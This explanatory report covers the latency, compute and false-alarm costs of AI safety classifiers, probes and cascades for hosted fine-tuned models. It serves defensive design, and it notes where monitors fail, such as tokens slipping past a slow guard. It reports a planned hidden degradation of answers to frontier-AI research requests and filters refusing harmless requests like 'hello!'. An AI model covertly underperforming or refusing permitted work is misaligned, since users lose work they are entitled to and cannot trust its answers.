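### Checking every token

A fast enough filter can check each token before the next one arrives. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels every token safe, unsafe or controversial. The application sends the user's prompt to this classifier and to the served model at the same time, so the model can start running before the input check finishes.

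Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured whether such filters can keep up. They compare the filter's time per decision, r, with the served model's average time per token, g:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{g}$$

The ratio ρ is the time a guard model takes per decision divided by the time the main model takes per token. If ρ is below 1, the guard's decision arrives before the next token. The researchers' guard models, which have between 0.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Llama 3 took 9.8 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters and 99.2 milliseconds with 70 billion. The largest guard therefore had a ρ of 0.97 with the smaller Llama 3 model and 0.10 with the larger one.

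A ratio of 0.97 leaves almost no margin, since a brief slowdown could let a token through unchecked. Kavumba and colleagues used standard research software and expect both kinds of model to run faster in a commercial service. A provider that speeds up only the served model could raise the ratio above 1. The filter would then have to check several tokens at a time to keep up.

If the harmful text has already appeared, even an instant decision to block it is too late. Kavumba and colleagues therefore trained their filter to predict how harmful an answer is likely to become. For each partial answer in the training data, they had four models write four continuations each, scored the 16 results and used the average score as the training target. The largest version of the filter flagged 92.6% of harmful answers by the end of the sentence where the harm began, and missed 4.9% altogether. The comparable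 Qwen3Guard model flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%.

The forecasts depend on which models write the continuations. Kavumba and colleagues warn that if these models refuse too readily, partial answers will look safer than they are. The training data for a filter for hosted fine-tuning should probably include continuations from some tuned models that no longer refuse, because those models are more likely to continue a partial answer into harmful content.

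Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check has an independent probability q of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, the chance that at least one of n checks does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each of 16 independent checks has a 0.5% chance (q) of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, the chance of at least one false alarm is 7.7%. Real checks overlap, because each one covers the same text plus a little more, so the errors add up more slowly. *SentGuard*'s filter wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point, averaged over five tests. On one of these tests, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model for complete answers flagged 45.39% of harmless answers when it judged them before they were complete, compared with 12.59% for the streaming version. Kavumba and colleagues reduce false alarms by acting only after two unsafe decisions in a row, which means waiting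 for one more token.

### How Anthropic cut the computing

Sharma and colleagues reported that their 2025 pair of classifiers added about 23% to the computing needed to run the served model (Anthropic puts it at 23.7%). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured their later systems against their own version of this pair. The third column below assumes that their version also added 23.7%:

| System | Computing, relative to the older pair | Implied addition to the served model's computing |
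|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The last figure fits Anthropic's estimate of about 1% extra on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The match is only approximate because the systems protected different models.

Replacing the exchange classifier with the two-stage cascade cut computing by a factor of 5.4. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in their earlier study of probes, give the cost of a cascade as

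$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on everything and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In the two-stage version, C₁ is about a third of C₂ and f is about 10%. If C₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

By this formula, the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on everything. The rest of the 5.4-fold cut came from newer models and more efficient software, which alone reduced the second-stage classifier's compute to a third of what the old exchange classifier used. The rounded figures aren't fully consistent, since multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives 6.9 instead of 5.4.

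The first stage used most of the computing, so escalating less traffic would have saved little. Halving f would have cut the total from 0.43 to 0.38. The final system's probe uses almost no computing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. That matches the eightfold cut Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Together, the two changes mean the final system uses about a fortieth of the computing the exchange classifier does.

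The 1% figure is an average over ordinary traffic. If it comes from escalating 5.5% of exchanges, running the second stage on everything would add about 18%. A pesticide maker's questions might look suspicious to the probe far more often. At a 60% escalation rate (an invented figure), the filter would add about 11% for that customer.

### What this means for tuned models

A single text filter can serve every customer's adapter. The provider loads it once and doesn't have to retrain it for each new tuned model, though some customers may need a different threshold. But customers often tune small models to save money, and a filter adds proportionally more to the cost of running a small model than a large one.

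For each token, a language model does about two arithmetic operations per weight. If the filter processes the same text once, the extra arithmetic is therefore roughly the filter's size divided by the served model's:

| Filter | Served model with 3 billion weights | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 20% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| 4 billion | 133% | 50% | 5.7% |
| 8 billion | 267% | 100% | 11.4% |

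An 8-billion-parameter filter doubles the arithmetic for a tuned model of the same size. The bill may rise by less, because chips can process existing text in large blocks but have to generate new text one token at a time. But a filter that reprocesses the whole answer so far with every new chunk would process 1,360 tokens for a 160-token answer in 16 chunks, 8.5 times as many as the answer contains. Providers avoid this by storing and reusing the filter's earlier calculations.

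Customers may accept a filter that doubles the cost of running a tuned model. For example, a customer who replaces a large model that costs $100 a day with a tuned one that costs $10 still saves 80% if the filter adds another $10. The added cost is a bigger problem for a provider that competes on price with hosts that run no filter.

Probes add almost no computation to each request, even on a small model, but the provider may have to adjust or retrain them for each tuned model.

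Retraining a probe on two million tokens, as in the earlier example, takes about as much arithmetic as running a same-sized text filter on two million tokens of a customer's traffic. Once the customer's traffic passes that amount, the probe uses less computing overall. A busy customer may get there within hours, but one who barely uses their tuned model may never do so. This comparison leaves out engineers' time, and a probe that saves computing may still be the weaker filter.

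### Counting wrongly blocked requests

The 2025 classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of production traffic, while the final 2026 system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 3,800 compared with 500. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report these rates for the systems they built themselves:

| System | Share of production traffic refused | Per million exchanges |
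|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 500 |

On these figures, the final system refuses only about 32% less often than the older pair and somewhat more often than the other two. Its main advantage is that it uses less computing. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and includes all flags, even any correct ones, so the system should wrongly flag fewer than 500 harmless exchanges per million.

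Customers may pay for a request even when a filter blocks it. Microsoft charges for processing a blocked prompt and for the tokens a model has written before the filter stops an answer.

### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected that this hidden restriction would hinder academic research and make it hard to trust any Anthropic release. Anthropic reversed the plan within days and apologised. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing such requests altogether.

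The other complaint was that the filter flagged harmless requests. The day after launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter flagged the question, though it later got an ordinary answer. Mike Famulare, a research scientist who uses Anthropic's programming agent, reported that the filter was triggered in nearly every one of his sessions, including one where he had typed only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. One user's experience doesn't show how common the problem was.

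Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions affected is hard to interpret because, as Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had ten requests (an invented figure) and 5% of sessions triggered a filter, the chance per request would be about 0.5%. An agent that sent 500 requests during a long job would then trigger the filter at least once with a probability of

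$$1 - 0.95^{500/10} \approx 92\%$$

This assumes that flags are independent. In practice they cluster by subject, so many long jobs would finish without a flag, while a job in biology might trigger the filter repeatedly.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many of these errors. Fable 5 has the same underlying hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic decided in April not to release to the public. A US export restriction later made Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks. When it returned in July, Techzine reported that its wider safety margin covered some clearly harmless uses. Anthropic says it is working to make the filters more precise.

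### Sending flagged requests to another model

Most requests that Fable 5's filters flag get an answer instead of a refusal, because Anthropic can send them to a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user about the switch. This fallback limits the damage from a false alarm. If the request really was harmful, the weaker model should be less able to help with it.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports tests by Vals AI, which evaluates language models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for flagged questions, and about 56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. Across all the tests, counting them as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 percentage points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

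A provider that hosts fine-tuned models could use the customer's base model as the fallback for flagged requests. If the customer's training is in an adapter, the provider can do this by running the model without the adapter. The base model still has the refusals that tuning removed, so it would refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The provider should still filter the new answer, because some harmful requests also get past a base model's refusals.

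The provider could then set a lower threshold and catch more harmful content. Suppose a fallback answer is worth a share v of the tuned model's answer to the customer. If F is the false positive rate, the average loss per harmless request is

$$F \times (1 - v)$$

When the filter blocks flagged requests, v is 0. If the provider instead sends them to the base model, and its answers are worth 80% as much as the tuned model's (v = 0.8), the provider can flag five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss.

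That may be realistic for the insurer, whose employees could edit a letter written in the wrong style. The retailer's software needs a code such as "B7", so a paragraph from the base model would be useless or might crash it. The base model could not interpret the pesticide maker's private compound names. A provider could add some of the customer's instructions and training examples to the flagged prompt. This would make the request longer but might recover some of the benefit of fine-tuning. There seem to be no published tests of how well this works.

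Switching to the base model is simplest when the filter flags the request before the tuned model starts writing. If the filter flags an answer halfway through, the application has to discard the text and start again. The provider should give the base model only the original conversation, since the unfinished answer could lead it to continue the harmful content.

The provider also needs to say which model wrote each answer, as Anthropic now does for Fable 5. Otherwise, the insurer could read the base model's letters, conclude that its own fine-tuning had failed, and pay to tune the model again. A label also lets the retailer's software reject the fallback answer and send the complaint to a person.
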